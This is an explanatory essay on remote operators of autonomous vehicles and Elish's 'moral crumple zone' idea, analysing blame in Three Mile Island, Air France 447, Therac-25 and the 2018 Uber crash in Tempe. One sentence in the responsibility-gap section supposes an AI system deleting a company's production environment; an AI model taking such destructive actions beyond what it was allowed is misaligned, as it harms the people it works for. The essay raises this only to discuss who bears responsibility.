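# Remote operators as moral crumple zones when autonomous robots fail

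## The people behind an autonomous robot and what it means to be responsible

An autonomous robot, such as a driverless car, a delivery robot or a drone, moves without continuous human control. For most of these robots, companies still employ people to watch them, answer their requests for help or, more rarely, drive them remotely. When a robot does harm, one of these workers may be the nearest human to the event. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a worker a moral crumple zone if they bear the blame for a failure of an automated system over which they had limited control.

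In a hypothetical case, an empty driverless car stops at night in front of a long dark line across the road because its software cannot classify the line as an object or a shadow. The car sends a camera picture and a question to an office several hundred miles away, where an employee looks at the picture for a few seconds and answers that the line is a shadow. The car drives on, but the line is a fire hose in use, which bursts under the wheels and injures a firefighter.

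Who is responsible? The employee gave the wrong answer, but the software acted on it, engineers had decided what the picture would show, and the company had chosen to send such questions to a remote worker. The case is invented, but the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a similar real one, in which a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker answered its query incorrectly. A useful answer in either case depends on what the worker could see and do, and on what we mean by "responsible".

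### Who watches, who answers and who drives

A remote operator is anyone who helps or controls a robot from a distance, but the rest of the vocabulary is inconsistent. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* that a United Nations working document uses "remote management" to cover remote driving, monitoring and assistance, while a well-known survey uses it only for activities unrelated to driving. Most remote operation falls into four roles.

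| Role | What the person sees | What the person can do | Does the robot move without them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | The road itself, from the seat of a test vehicle | Steer and brake at any moment | Yes, until they take over |
| Remote driver | Camera pictures and vehicle data, with a short delay | Steer, brake and accelerate | Not while they are driving |
| Remote assistant | Pictures and data that accompany a request | Answer a question, approve a plan, suggest a path | Yes, though it may wait for an answer |
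| Fleet supervisor | The status of many vehicles, and more detail on one that reports a problem | Release or propose a manoeuvre, or switch a vehicle's automation off | Yes |

The safety driver must watch the automation and take over when it fails. AVSC (2019), an industry safety consortium, calls this person an "in-vehicle fallback test driver" in its guidance on selection and training. In principle, nobody in the table has more control, since the safety driver sees the road through the windscreen and can reach the pedals. For most of a trip, however, the safety driver isn't driving but must stay ready to take over.

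Under the international engineering definition reproduced in FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), a remote driver performs some or all of the driving in real time from a distance and has authority to overrule the automated driving system, the hardware and software that otherwise drive the vehicle. The British standards body BSI (2023) defines driving more broadly, to include monitoring the road from afar with a view to immediate, safety-critical intervention, even if the person never touches a control. A worker who only monitors the road this way could therefore be a driver under BSI's definition but an observer under the international one.

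American companies mostly deny having remote drivers. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Edward Markey that its remote staff cannot steer, brake or accelerate a truck. Tesla told him by letter that direct control is a last resort, and that an operator can take over only at 2 mph or less and can then drive at no more than 10 mph. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has a tool that lets specially trained agents prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, off a fast road and onto the shoulder. According to Waymo's letter of February 2026, nobody had yet used it outside training.

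Whether a remote worker is driving depends on where their input enters the vehicle's system. Shi and colleagues divide the vehicle's software into stages for sensing the surroundings, planning a movement and acting on the plan. If the person's input enters at the sensing or planning stage, the person is a remote assistant and the software is still driving. If the input goes straight to the controllers or actuators, such as the steering and brakes, the person is a remote driver. An assistant might even turn a steering wheel in the control centre, provided the software treats the movement only as a hint about whether to go around an object or over it. The employee in the fire hose case is an assistant by this test, because they told the software what an object was and left the rest to it.

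A remote assistant typically sees only a small part of a trip. Waymo's agents do not watch any vehicle continuously. They spend some seconds on a request, then return to a pool to wait for one from another car. In the vast majority of cases, the software resolves the problem itself before an agent answers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, which makes continuous watching impossible. Because agents respond only to requests, they miss failures that the software does not detect. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman identifies the danger as a vehicle that misinterprets its situation, does not detect the error and so does not request help.

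The companies describe what assistants provide as advice, which the software may refuse. That is true as far as it goes, but the word can understate what an answer does. Suppose that the software has detected something in the road and an assistant tells it that the area is drivable. Shi and colleagues warn that the software may then disregard the object it had detected, and that its collision avoidance is no longer reliable there. They conclude that the assistant must keep monitoring the vehicle in such a case. All seven companies that answered Senator Markey gave assurances that their software would ignore dangerous guidance. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* doubts this, citing the Austin incident, and adds that none of the seven would disclose how often its staff intervene. The doubt seems reasonable. Software can refuse advice that it can recognise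 as dangerous, and a car that could have recognised the hose would have had less need to ask. (Waymo does say that its cars also ask when they could confidently proceed.)

The fleet supervisor has the most senior-sounding title but perhaps the least control over any one vehicle. In 2021, Germany created a version of the role called the "technical supervisor", who evaluates the situation when a vehicle signals that it cannot continue, approves the manoeuvre it proposes or suggests another, and may deactivate the vehicle. The law does not require continuous monitoring, and the vehicle must still check every manoeuvre and must not carry out one that would endanger somebody. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox says the staff who monitor its fleet are not "in the loop" until a vehicle requests help. The *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022) describes remote monitoring as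 leaving "very limited intervention possibilities".

### Four meanings of "responsible"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of "responsible" using a story about a drunken sea captain, which *Hart on Responsibility* examines. Many later classifications derive from his distinctions. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) adapt them to automated systems. They leave out one sense, the mental capacity that makes someone a responsible agent at all, because they assume the people concerned have it. They also treat moral responsibility as a separate category.

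One sense of being responsible for harm is having caused it. Porter and colleagues count a condition as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice to produce the injury. This is a low bar. The employee's answer meets it, but so do the design that made that answer decisive and the hose's position on the road. An investigator who reports only that the answer was a cause is therefore correct but tells readers little.

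Another sense of responsibility is having a duty, which comes with a role and exists before anything goes wrong. The employee had a duty to identify objects correctly, and the company had duties towards the people on the street. The software had only a task, because on Porter and colleagues' account a machine is neither a legal person nor a moral agent. They also say that a duty should be clear, suit its context, not interfere with the person's other duties, and be achievable with the person's abilities and support. Their example of an unachievable duty is taking over an autonomous vehicle instantly. *What's my role?* (2024) lists further problems: nobody has the duty, two parties have it, or nobody tells the person who has it. Having two parties with the same duty is a danger in remote assistance, because engineers may count on the assistant to spot the hose while the assistant counts on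 the software to refuse a bad answer.

A person who caused harm and had a duty to prevent it may still not deserve blame. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), an article on criminal law, distinguishes owing an explanation from deserving blame, which are easy to confuse. If I drive into your parked car, I owe you an explanation, and you may fairly demand one. Whether you may also blame me depends on the explanation, since I might have swerved to avoid a child, or the steering might have failed despite careful maintenance. The employee who called the hose a shadow certainly owes an explanation, but that doesn't settle whether they deserve blame.

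Legal liability means exposure to a legal sanction: paying compensation, obeying an order or suffering punishment. It can exist without blame. Under English law, a person who causes polluting matter to enter protected waters commits an offence even if they could not reasonably have known they were doing so. Blame can also exist without criminal liability. Carelessly breaking a vase deserves some blame but is not criminal damage, which requires at least recklessness. Employers also face vicarious liability, which means they must pay for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary for legal liability, whereas *What's my role?* allows vicarious responsibility without any causal contribution. This difference may matter little for a robot company, which will usually have contributed to the harm through the design or operation of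 the system.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually make blame depend on two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) calls the control condition and the epistemic condition. The person must have had enough control over what they did, and must have been suitably aware of what they were doing and its possible consequences. Both conditions are necessary, and on the usual view they are together sufficient.

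In the employee's case, the picture shows ten metres of unlit road. The fire engine is just outside the frame, and at that resolution a wet hose looks exactly like a shadow. The employee has a duty to classify the object and full control over which answer to give, but lacks knowledge through no fault of their own. They caused the injury, in the sense above, but do not deserve blame for it. If they instead recognise the hose one second after answering, when the session has closed and their screen offers no command to stop the car, they have knowledge but no control from then on.

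Ignorance does not always excuse a mistake. If a second camera view was one click away and the rules required the employee to check it, their ignorance may itself be blameworthy. Some philosophers hold that a person is directly to blame only if they had the relevant belief consciously in mind when they acted, so any blame for an unwitting mistake must trace back to an earlier mistake they made knowingly. Others find this far too lenient, because a babysitter who knows of a child's allergy but forgets it and serves the wrong food still seems blameworthy. Much of the argument about inattentive supervisors depends on this dispute, because a safety driver whose mind has wandered is not thinking about the risk at that moment but has known all along that the job was to watch.

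Control also comes in degrees, and overseers seem to notice when they lose it. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 participants oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Each time, a screen listed six possible actions, and a decision aid left six, four, two or one of them selectable. The last situation led to a crash whatever the participant selected. Participants with one selectable action felt less responsible than the others, and felt they had caused less and known less. Cutting the options from six to two did not significantly change how responsible participants felt. The group with one option also made the most accurate decisions, which leaves designers with a trade-off between accuracy and the operator's sense of responsibility. The feelings of online volunteers cannot settle who deserves blame, but their judgments closely follow the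 two conditions for responsibility.

A person may have every control within reach and still be unable to use it in time. Automation complacency is the decline in a person's monitoring of a system that seldom fails. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes the pattern behind it, in which routine performance improves as automation increases, but people get worse at monitoring and at reacting to failures. When a failure comes, the supervisor has to notice it, interpret it, find their bearings on the road, choose an action, carry it out and steady the vehicle, and *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) cautions that a fast first response can still be a poor one, with harsh braking or a lurch sideways. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports an analysis of 520 takeover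 cases in which the average time to regain control was 2.72 seconds, with study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A car at 40 mph covers about 49 metres in 2.72 seconds. Data from four manufacturers' vehicles gave a shorter average of 1.14 seconds, so the laboratory figures may exaggerate the delay for some drivers, but a fair number of people need much longer than the average. These times also start from an alert, whereas a safety driver whose vehicle fails silently gets none and must first discover that something is wrong.

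## The moral crumple zone argument

Under US aviation guidance, an aircraft in a climb, cruise or descent must stay safe even if the pilot begins to correct an autopilot malfunction three seconds after recognising it. During an approach or other manoeuvres, the delay allowed is one second. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, a history of autopilots and the lawsuits about them, Elish and Hwang (2015) wrote that they knew of no study that supported either figure.

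Elish and Tim Hwang, colleagues at Data & Society, a research institute in New York, studied how responsibility shifted as autopilots took over more of the flying, and found that it had barely changed. In 1947 a US military aircraft crossed the Atlantic under the control of a program on punched cards, while most of the crew played cards and read books. Yet federal rules still make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld this. The pilot is responsible even for a mistake made because the autopilot gave false information.

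Some of the judgments look harsh. In *Klein v. United States*, a small plane crashed in the turbulence behind a jet, and the court traced the crash to the pilot's decision not to use the autopilot. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta*, the plaintiff argued that the crew had accidentally turned off the autopilot because its switch had no guard. The court held that a warning in the equipment manual was a kind of guard, and the manufacturer won.

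Elish and Hwang call the early cases mixed, though their paper's title suggests a more uniform record. In *Federal Insurance Co. v. Piper Aircraft*, an appeals court upheld a verdict against the manufacturer because the autopilot had malfunctioned. When a malfunctioning autopilot threw an airliner about and injured a passenger, a California court required the airline to prove that it could not have prevented the accident. Elish and Hwang's history shows that plaintiffs rarely beat autopilot manufacturers, partly because a crash tends to destroy the evidence. It doesn't show that pilots paid, since, as they note, a "responsible" pilot usually means a responsible airline. They called the human operator a "liability sponge", who bears liability for actions that many parties contributed to.

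Elish then replaced the sponge metaphor with the crumple zone. Her Slate article for a general audience, *Letting Autopilot Off the Hook* (2016), describes pilots as moral crumple zones, and *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) develops the idea at length. A sponge only absorbs, but a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's version, the human absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system.

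### The argument in steps

Elish doesn't set out her argument formally, but it comes to something like this:

1. In an automated system, many parties share control over what happens, including the operator, the designers of the software and displays, the managers and the regulators.
2. Law and custom nevertheless leave responsibility for the outcome with the operator nearest to it.
3. After a failure, officials and journalists concentrate on what that operator did last.
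4. A person deserves blame only to the extent that they controlled the outcome and could know what was happening.
5. So the operator receives more blame than they deserve.
6. While attention rests on the operator, the technology looks faultless, and the people who built and manage it escape blame that they deserve.

The claims about shared control, assigned responsibility and press attention are factual, and must hold for each accident separately. The claim about what a person deserves is moral. Elish largely takes it for granted, and it restates the control and knowledge conditions for moral responsibility that most philosophers accept. If all four claims are true of an accident, then people blame the operator too much.

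The last step does not follow from the others, because a newspaper reader who blames a pilot can blame the manufacturer too. To show that the operator shields the technology from blame, Elish needs evidence that attention to the operator draws attention away from the technology. Her argument also requires that the makers deserve some blame.

### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off the water that carries heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit while trying to clear a clogged pipe. The reactor shut itself down as designed, and backup systems started. Then a relief valve opened to release pressure and failed to close, so cooling water drained away. Replacement water could not get through because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier.

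According to Elish, nothing in the control room showed the position of those closed valves, and no instrument showed the level of cooling water directly. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They concluded that the system had too much water and switched off the remaining emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

The operators' decision helped cause the damage, but they based it on false information from the plant's instruments. Managers knew about the clogged pipe, which had been giving trouble for weeks, but had chosen not to shut the reactor down to fix it. They had also told workers to carry out and document valve tests in a way that saved time and money.

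Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The presidential commission that investigated described systemic problems and recommended better control room design, but it also wrote that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Managers and designers make errors too, but Elish observes that "human error" in such statements generally means operator error. Twenty years later, a journalist was still telling a television audience that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone, which may well be true but doesn't explain why they turned the pumps off.

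### Air France 447

In Slate, Elish called Air France Flight 447 the clearest example of a moral crumple zone. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its Pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. Without reliable readings, the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers switched to a mode that did not prevent stalls. One of the two junior pilots at the controls pulled the nose up. Pushing the nose down to recover from a stall is a basic principle of flying, but he kept trying to climb.

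The aircraft's design made the mistake harder to notice. When the nose was at its steepest, the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned, so the correct action set off the alarm. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The plane hit the Atlantic less than five minutes after the sensors froze, and all 228 people aboard died.

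In their final report in 2012, French investigators gave several causes, including the feedback from the aircraft's systems and the crew's training and response. American news outlets led with the pilots. In the story that Elish quotes, CNN mentioned only in the second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes.

Elish's explanation lies in how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if, among other things, the pilot has the specified time to take over when something goes wrong. The autopilot on Flight 447 disconnected as its designers intended. But nobody certifies the pilot and the autopilot as a pair, so when the handover goes badly, the pilot is the only part that can be said to have malfunctioned. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, point out that accidents can occur even when no single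 component has failed.

She overstates the point. The guidance she cites covers small aircraft, and airliners such as the A330 fall under different rules. The Pitot tubes also froze, so the pilot was not the only component to fail. But certifying the autopilot alone does seem to leave the handover unexamined, which is where this flight went wrong.

### The verdict on Air France and Airbus

In August 2019, the year Elish published her paper, investigating judges dismissed the criminal case against Airbus and Air France over the crash. An appeal chamber revived it in 2021, but the trial court acquitted both companies in 2023. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), the trial judges accepted that the companies had been imprudent in some respects but found "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident.

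On 21 May 2026, the Paris court of appeal reversed that decision, convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

Most of the faults that the Cour d'appel de Paris found were failures to give the crew information, procedures or training they should have had. The court faulted Airbus because no message on the cockpit display explained the cause of the failure in the first seconds. Airbus had not introduced the relevant stall recovery procedure before the accident, although experts told the court that the plane was still recoverable at 35,000 feet. It had also rated the sensor failure "major" rather than "hazardous", which the judges said had prevented the European regulator from ordering corrective action. Air France had not trained its crews for the situation and had not made proper use of similar incidents its crews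 had experienced in 2008 and 2009. The court said of each fault, in much the same words, that it had contributed indirectly but certainly to the deaths.

The judges rejected outright the defence's argument that only the pilots' errors caused the crash. Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that the presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, criticised the trial court for overlooking the chain of causes within which the pilots had acted. The appeal court did not rule out pilot error, but Madec said of the pilots that "nothing can be held against them". The French airline pilots' union, the SNPL, had joined the case as a civil party. In its statement on the verdict, the SNPL (2026) said it had always found it unacceptable to place sole responsibility on the pilots.

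On whether people blamed the pilots too much, Elish could hardly have hoped for a better result. A court that heard two months of evidence agreed with her about who had failed whom, and it did so against companies that had consistently pointed to pilot error. (The pilots were not defendants, so Madec's remark about them is an opinion and not a verdict.)

The judgment is awkward for her claim that blaming the pilots protected the manufacturer. If the pilots were a moral crumple zone, the companies were still held responsible in the end. One could reply that seventeen years is a long time to be protected, and that €225,000 is a trivial sum to Airbus. I think this reply has some force, but the better conclusion is that a moral crumple zone can be temporary, and that lawyers, families and a union can undo it with enough persistence.

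The convictions may also be overturned. Both companies said they would appeal to the Cour de Cassation, which reviews the law and not the facts, according to Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus stressed that the ruling contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the public prosecutors' submissions.

### Therac-25 and when to expect the pattern

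Elish does not think that every automated system has a moral crumple zone, and she gives the Therac-25 as a counterexample. This computerised radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. If a technician quickly typed a certain incorrect series of commands, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error indicating that it had not. The technician would then give the dose again. Although the technician was the nearest human and had made a typing mistake, lawsuits targeted the manufacturer, and a 1986 *New York Times* headline attributed a patient's death to a "Computer Mistake".

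Elish compares the three accidents to work out when the pattern is likely.

| Accident | When the public learned of the failure | What the operator could know | Did the system perform as designed? | Whom the press blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Within days | That something was wrong, but not what | Yes, in Elish's view, although a valve jammed | The operators |
| Air France 447 | At once, with the official causes three years later | Enough to react, in principle | Yes, after the sensors froze | The pilots |
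| Therac-25 | Nearly two years after the first overdose | Almost nothing, unless a patient reported pain | No | The computer |

She expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has had time to investigate. By the time the Therac-25 accidents became public, months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. This explanation does not fit Air France 447 well. The coverage she quotes dates from July 2012, three years after the crash, when the journalists who blamed the pilots already had a full official report.

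That leaves what the operator could know and whether the machine did what its designers intended. These two factors vary together across the three cases, which are too few to show which matters more. The Boeing 737 MAX may help to separate them. Kroll and colleagues report that Boeing, under business pressure, put a new subsystem into the aircraft without telling pilots how it differed from the version in a military tanker. Fatal accidents followed, and regulators grounded the whole fleet for well over a year. The subsystem did broadly what its designers intended, but the pilots didn't know enough about it to be plausible culprits. This suggests that what the operator could have known matters a good deal.

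If so, a remote assistant is exposed to blame. The assistant has seen a picture and given an answer, which looks like knowledge, and a car that drives on after receiving the answer is doing what its designers intended. In the fire hose case, both remaining conditions would suggest that the employee is to blame.

### Scapegoats and responsibility gaps

Elish wrote in Slate that the "moral crumple zone" metaphor "isn't just about scapegoating". Somebody has to choose a scapegoat, usually after the event and to hide something, whereas a moral crumple zone can arise without anyone intending it. The rule that makes the pilot responsible, the certificate that covers only the autopilot and the reporter's need for a short explanation can each be defensible alone, but together they still leave the pilot with the blame. Unlike a scapegoat, who can be anyone, a moral crumple zone is always the person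 in the operator's seat, a position that exists before the accident.

*Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) describes people who hand a decision to a technology in a way that keeps others from demanding an explanation of the results. This reverses the pattern Elish describes, in which blame falls on a human instead of the machine and its makers. A company could do both, for example by telling the public that the software made the decision and telling investigators that an operator approved it.

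The more important contrast is with the responsibility gap, a harm for which no person meets the conditions for being held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004. He argued that when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, its manufacturer can no longer predict or control what it does, and so cannot fairly be held responsible for it. In 2007, Robert Sparrow argued similarly that the programmer of an autonomous weapon can't foresee what it will do, the commander can't control it once it is in action, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Gogoshin (2024) quotes Matthias's warning that such gaps threaten "the moral framework of society", and cites Sparrow for the view that they would make it impossible to fight morally or legally with autonomous weapons.

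Matthias and Sparrow argue that nobody deserves blame for what a learning machine does, while Elish argues that the wrong person gets blamed. They could both be right about the same accident. Elish says that operators absorb responsibility when gaps in accountability arise, and that she is not trying to explain why the gaps occur. But the combination would damage her argument, because if nobody deserves blame, the manufacturer has not escaped any that it deserved, even though blaming the operator is still unfair. Elish and Hwang therefore need to deny that such gaps are common, and they do, since they view a computational agent as an extension of the engineers and designers who developed it.

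For the accidents Elish discusses, that seems right. Managers at Three Mile Island knew about the clogged pipe, and Airbus knew about the tubes. It is less obvious for software that learns its behaviour from data, because an engineer may be unable to predict what the system will do in a new situation. An essay on AIhub defends Elish and Hwang's view even here. If an AI system deletes a company's production environment, people gave it permission to do so, designed its training and authorised its use. This is a good reply when the damage depended on a permission that a careful person would have withheld, but a weaker one if every decision along the way was reasonable.

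### Objections

Some operators are at fault. Those at Three Mile Island overrode a safety system that was working correctly, and the pilot of Flight 447 got a basic manoeuvre wrong. The safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, which Elish also discusses, may have been watching a television programme. Elish accepts that the operators' actions at Three Mile Island "without a doubt" led to the accident and made it worse. Under her definition, an operator need only have had limited control and taken on blame for more than that, so someone who is partly at fault can still be a moral crumple zone for the rest.

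She also argues that the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft and may have lacked practice in flying by hand, so their mistake might be partly a product of the automation. This is plausible, but the same reasoning could excuse almost anybody. Managers work under pressure from owners, and engineers work to deadlines they didn't set. If working conditions excuse the pilots completely, they would seem to excuse the person who wrote the training programme too. Such conditions should reduce blame only as far as they took away a person's ability to know better or act differently, and that has to be established for each accident.

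Saying that people have misattributed blame also requires a standard of correct attribution, which Elish doesn't supply. The principle that blame should match control isn't enough, because nobody knows how to measure the share of control that a gauge's designer had over a meltdown.

A better candidate comes from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who set out two conditions for meaningful human control over an autonomous system, tracking and tracing. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of human teamwork with robot swarms in emergencies, summarises them. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant facts and to human reasons. Tracing requires a responsible person or institution that understands the system. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's own account, tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or operating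 the system to understand what it can do and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects.

In the fire hose case, the system fails the tracking condition because an excellent reason not to drive over the hose made no difference to what the car did. To apply the tracing condition, we look for someone who understood how much the car would rely on an answer based on one dark picture. The employee probably didn't understand this, but whoever chose the form of the question probably did, or should have. By this standard, blaming only the employee would be a misattribution. Blaming only the crew of Flight 447 would also be a misattribution on the appeal court's findings, since the companies were much better placed than the crew to understand the danger from icing.

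The standard tests whether people control a system. It can show that an operator shouldn't bear all the blame, but not how much of it they deserve. If nobody understands the system, tracing fails for everyone, leaving a responsibility gap and nobody better to blame. Applying the standard also takes evidence that investigators may not have. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* gives the example of logs that record what an operator could see when approving a decision, as well as the decision itself.

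Elish discusses a handful of accidents chosen to illustrate her idea, and her evidence about public blame consists mostly of selected headlines and quotations from the American press. This is not enough to estimate how often operators take the blame for automated systems. Accident cases also leave out every failure that an operator caught in time. Elish and Hwang also give broader evidence, noting that the National Transportation Safety Board attributed most US airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 to the crew. But those findings are evidence of misattribution only if the crews did not make most of the decisive errors. Cases in which the company is held responsible are not hard to find. In September 2026 a Paris criminal court convicted the airline Swiftair of involuntary manslaughter over a crash in the Sahel that killed 116 people, as France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026) reports.

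Elish would probably accept much of this. She calls the concept a "provocation" and says she aims to draw attention to a dynamic, not to offer new insight into the accidents themselves. A few cases are enough to show that the pattern exists, and her own example of the Therac-25 is evidence that it isn't universal. Experiments on blame and systematic records of prosecutions are better suited than case studies to measuring how common it is.

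Finally, Elish says that her paper is about cultural perceptions of blame, not legal liability. An operator whom newspapers blame may never face a charge or a claim for damages, and in many accidents the employer will pay. So even if she is right about the headlines, the law may still treat operators fairly. She answers that public perceptions can enter legal processes through press coverage and official accident reports. This is believable, but she offers it only as a possibility and doesn't trace it through a particular case. Air France 447 seems to show the reverse, because the Paris appeal judges took nearly the opposite view of the pilots from the American headlines. She also suggests that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. A remote operator who has read that they caused a crash might accept a dismissal or a plea bargain that a lawyer would have told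 them to fight.

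## What caused the Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo SUV that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel, within reach of the brake pedal. The crash is a hard case for the moral crumple zone argument because Vasquez had more direct control than any remote assistant has. If she could have prevented the crash by doing her job, she deserves at least some of the blame.

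The National Transportation Safety Board took 20 months to investigate the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019, HAR-19/03), combines the car's sensor data with video of the driver, phone records and tests at the scene.

### The last six seconds

Uber's automated driving system had been in control for 19 minutes. To decide whether an object might get in the car's way, the software classified it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and a goal typical of its class. For example, it expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along the lane. The software gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the object's previous positions and started again.

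| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software treated Herzberg | What Vasquez did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | An unknown object, stationary | Looked down |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | A vehicle, stationary | Looked down |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | A vehicle travelling along the next lane | Looked down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Looked down |
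| 2.6 | 44.6 | A bicycle, stationary | Looked down |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | A bicycle travelling along the next lane | Looked down |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | An unknown object partly in the car's lane, to be steered around | Looked down |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | A bicycle in the car's path, with a collision imminent | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The same, with an alarm and a plan to slow gently | Eyes on the road |
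| 0.02 | 39.0 | (Vasquez had taken over) | Began to steer left |

Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but the software never predicted that she would cross. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the earlier positions that would have shown her moving across the road. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. As a result, the software took 4.4 seconds after first detecting her to recognise an emergency.

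Uber designed the software to hold back for one second when avoiding a collision required very hard braking, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. The delay gave the software time to check for a false alarm and the driver time to take over, but no sound alerted the driver when it began. After the delay, the car would brake if it could still prevent the collision within Uber's braking limits. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. So Vasquez heard the alarm 0.2 seconds before the impact and pressed the brake 0.7 seconds after the impact.

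Vasquez had been looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her personal phone before setting off. Her account on a video service streamed a television programme from 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, until after the crash. She spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down, including 26.5 seconds without a break on the same part of Mill Avenue during the previous lap. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet for recording problems, but the tablet's data contradict this. The human-factors consultant Marc Green writes in *Death By Uber 4* that she said she was using the messaging app Slack for work. Whichever explanation is correct, her eyes were off the road for about five of the last six seconds.

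### Could an attentive driver have stopped?

Tempe police tested the road surface and found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 20 mph every second. A car's stopping distance is d = v²/2a, where v is its speed and a its deceleration. At 44 mph (19.7 metres per second) and 0.92 g (9.0 metres per second squared), that comes to about 21 metres. Based on its recorded speeds, the car was that far from Herzberg about 1.1 seconds before the recorded moment of impact, so full braking had to begin by then for the car to stop before reaching her.

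The car left the curve before the crash site 3.9 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculates that the driver had to brake within the next 1.9 seconds to stop in time, or at least 2.0 seconds before impact. It seems to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds needed to stop from the time remaining. But a braking car takes longer to reach the same spot, so the driver had about 2.8 seconds after the curve to start braking, rather than 1.9.

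Whether that was enough depends on when she would have noticed Herzberg and how fast she would have reacted. The table assumes the car keeps to its recorded speeds until the driver brakes, then decelerates at 0.92 g.

| When the driver notices Herzberg | Reacts in 1 second | Reacts in 1.5 seconds | Reacts in 2.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 seconds before impact, on leaving the curve | Stops | Stops | Stops |
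| 2.3 seconds before, at the distance the police assumed | Stops | Hits her at 21 mph | Hits her at 39 mph |
| 2.0 seconds before, when she appears on the video | Hits her at 13 mph | Hits her at 30 mph | Hits her at 39 mph |

The police were more confident than this table justifies. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018), officers calculated that an attentive driver could have reacted 143 feet (44 metres) away and stopped with 42.6 feet (13 metres) to spare. That calculation holds only if the driver starts braking within about half a second. Equipment World's *Tempe Police* (2018) gives the police estimate of Vasquez's reaction time as 0.50 seconds, which would be very fast for a person surprised at night. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the same driver would hit Herzberg at 21 mph.

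Which row of the table applies depends on how dark the road was. Herzberg wore a dark coat, and her bicycle had no reflectors facing the car. On the video from the car's forward camera, she appears only about two seconds before impact, with her shoes visible first. The NTSB warns that the camera made the road look much darker than it was. Four nights later, a police officer driving the same car saw a colleague in similar clothes, with a bicycle, from 637 feet (194 metres). That test has a weakness, since the officer was driving at 5 mph and presumably knew that somebody would be there. The investigators also found that the streetlights lit Herzberg's path well enough for a driver to see her moving, and that nothing blocked the view.

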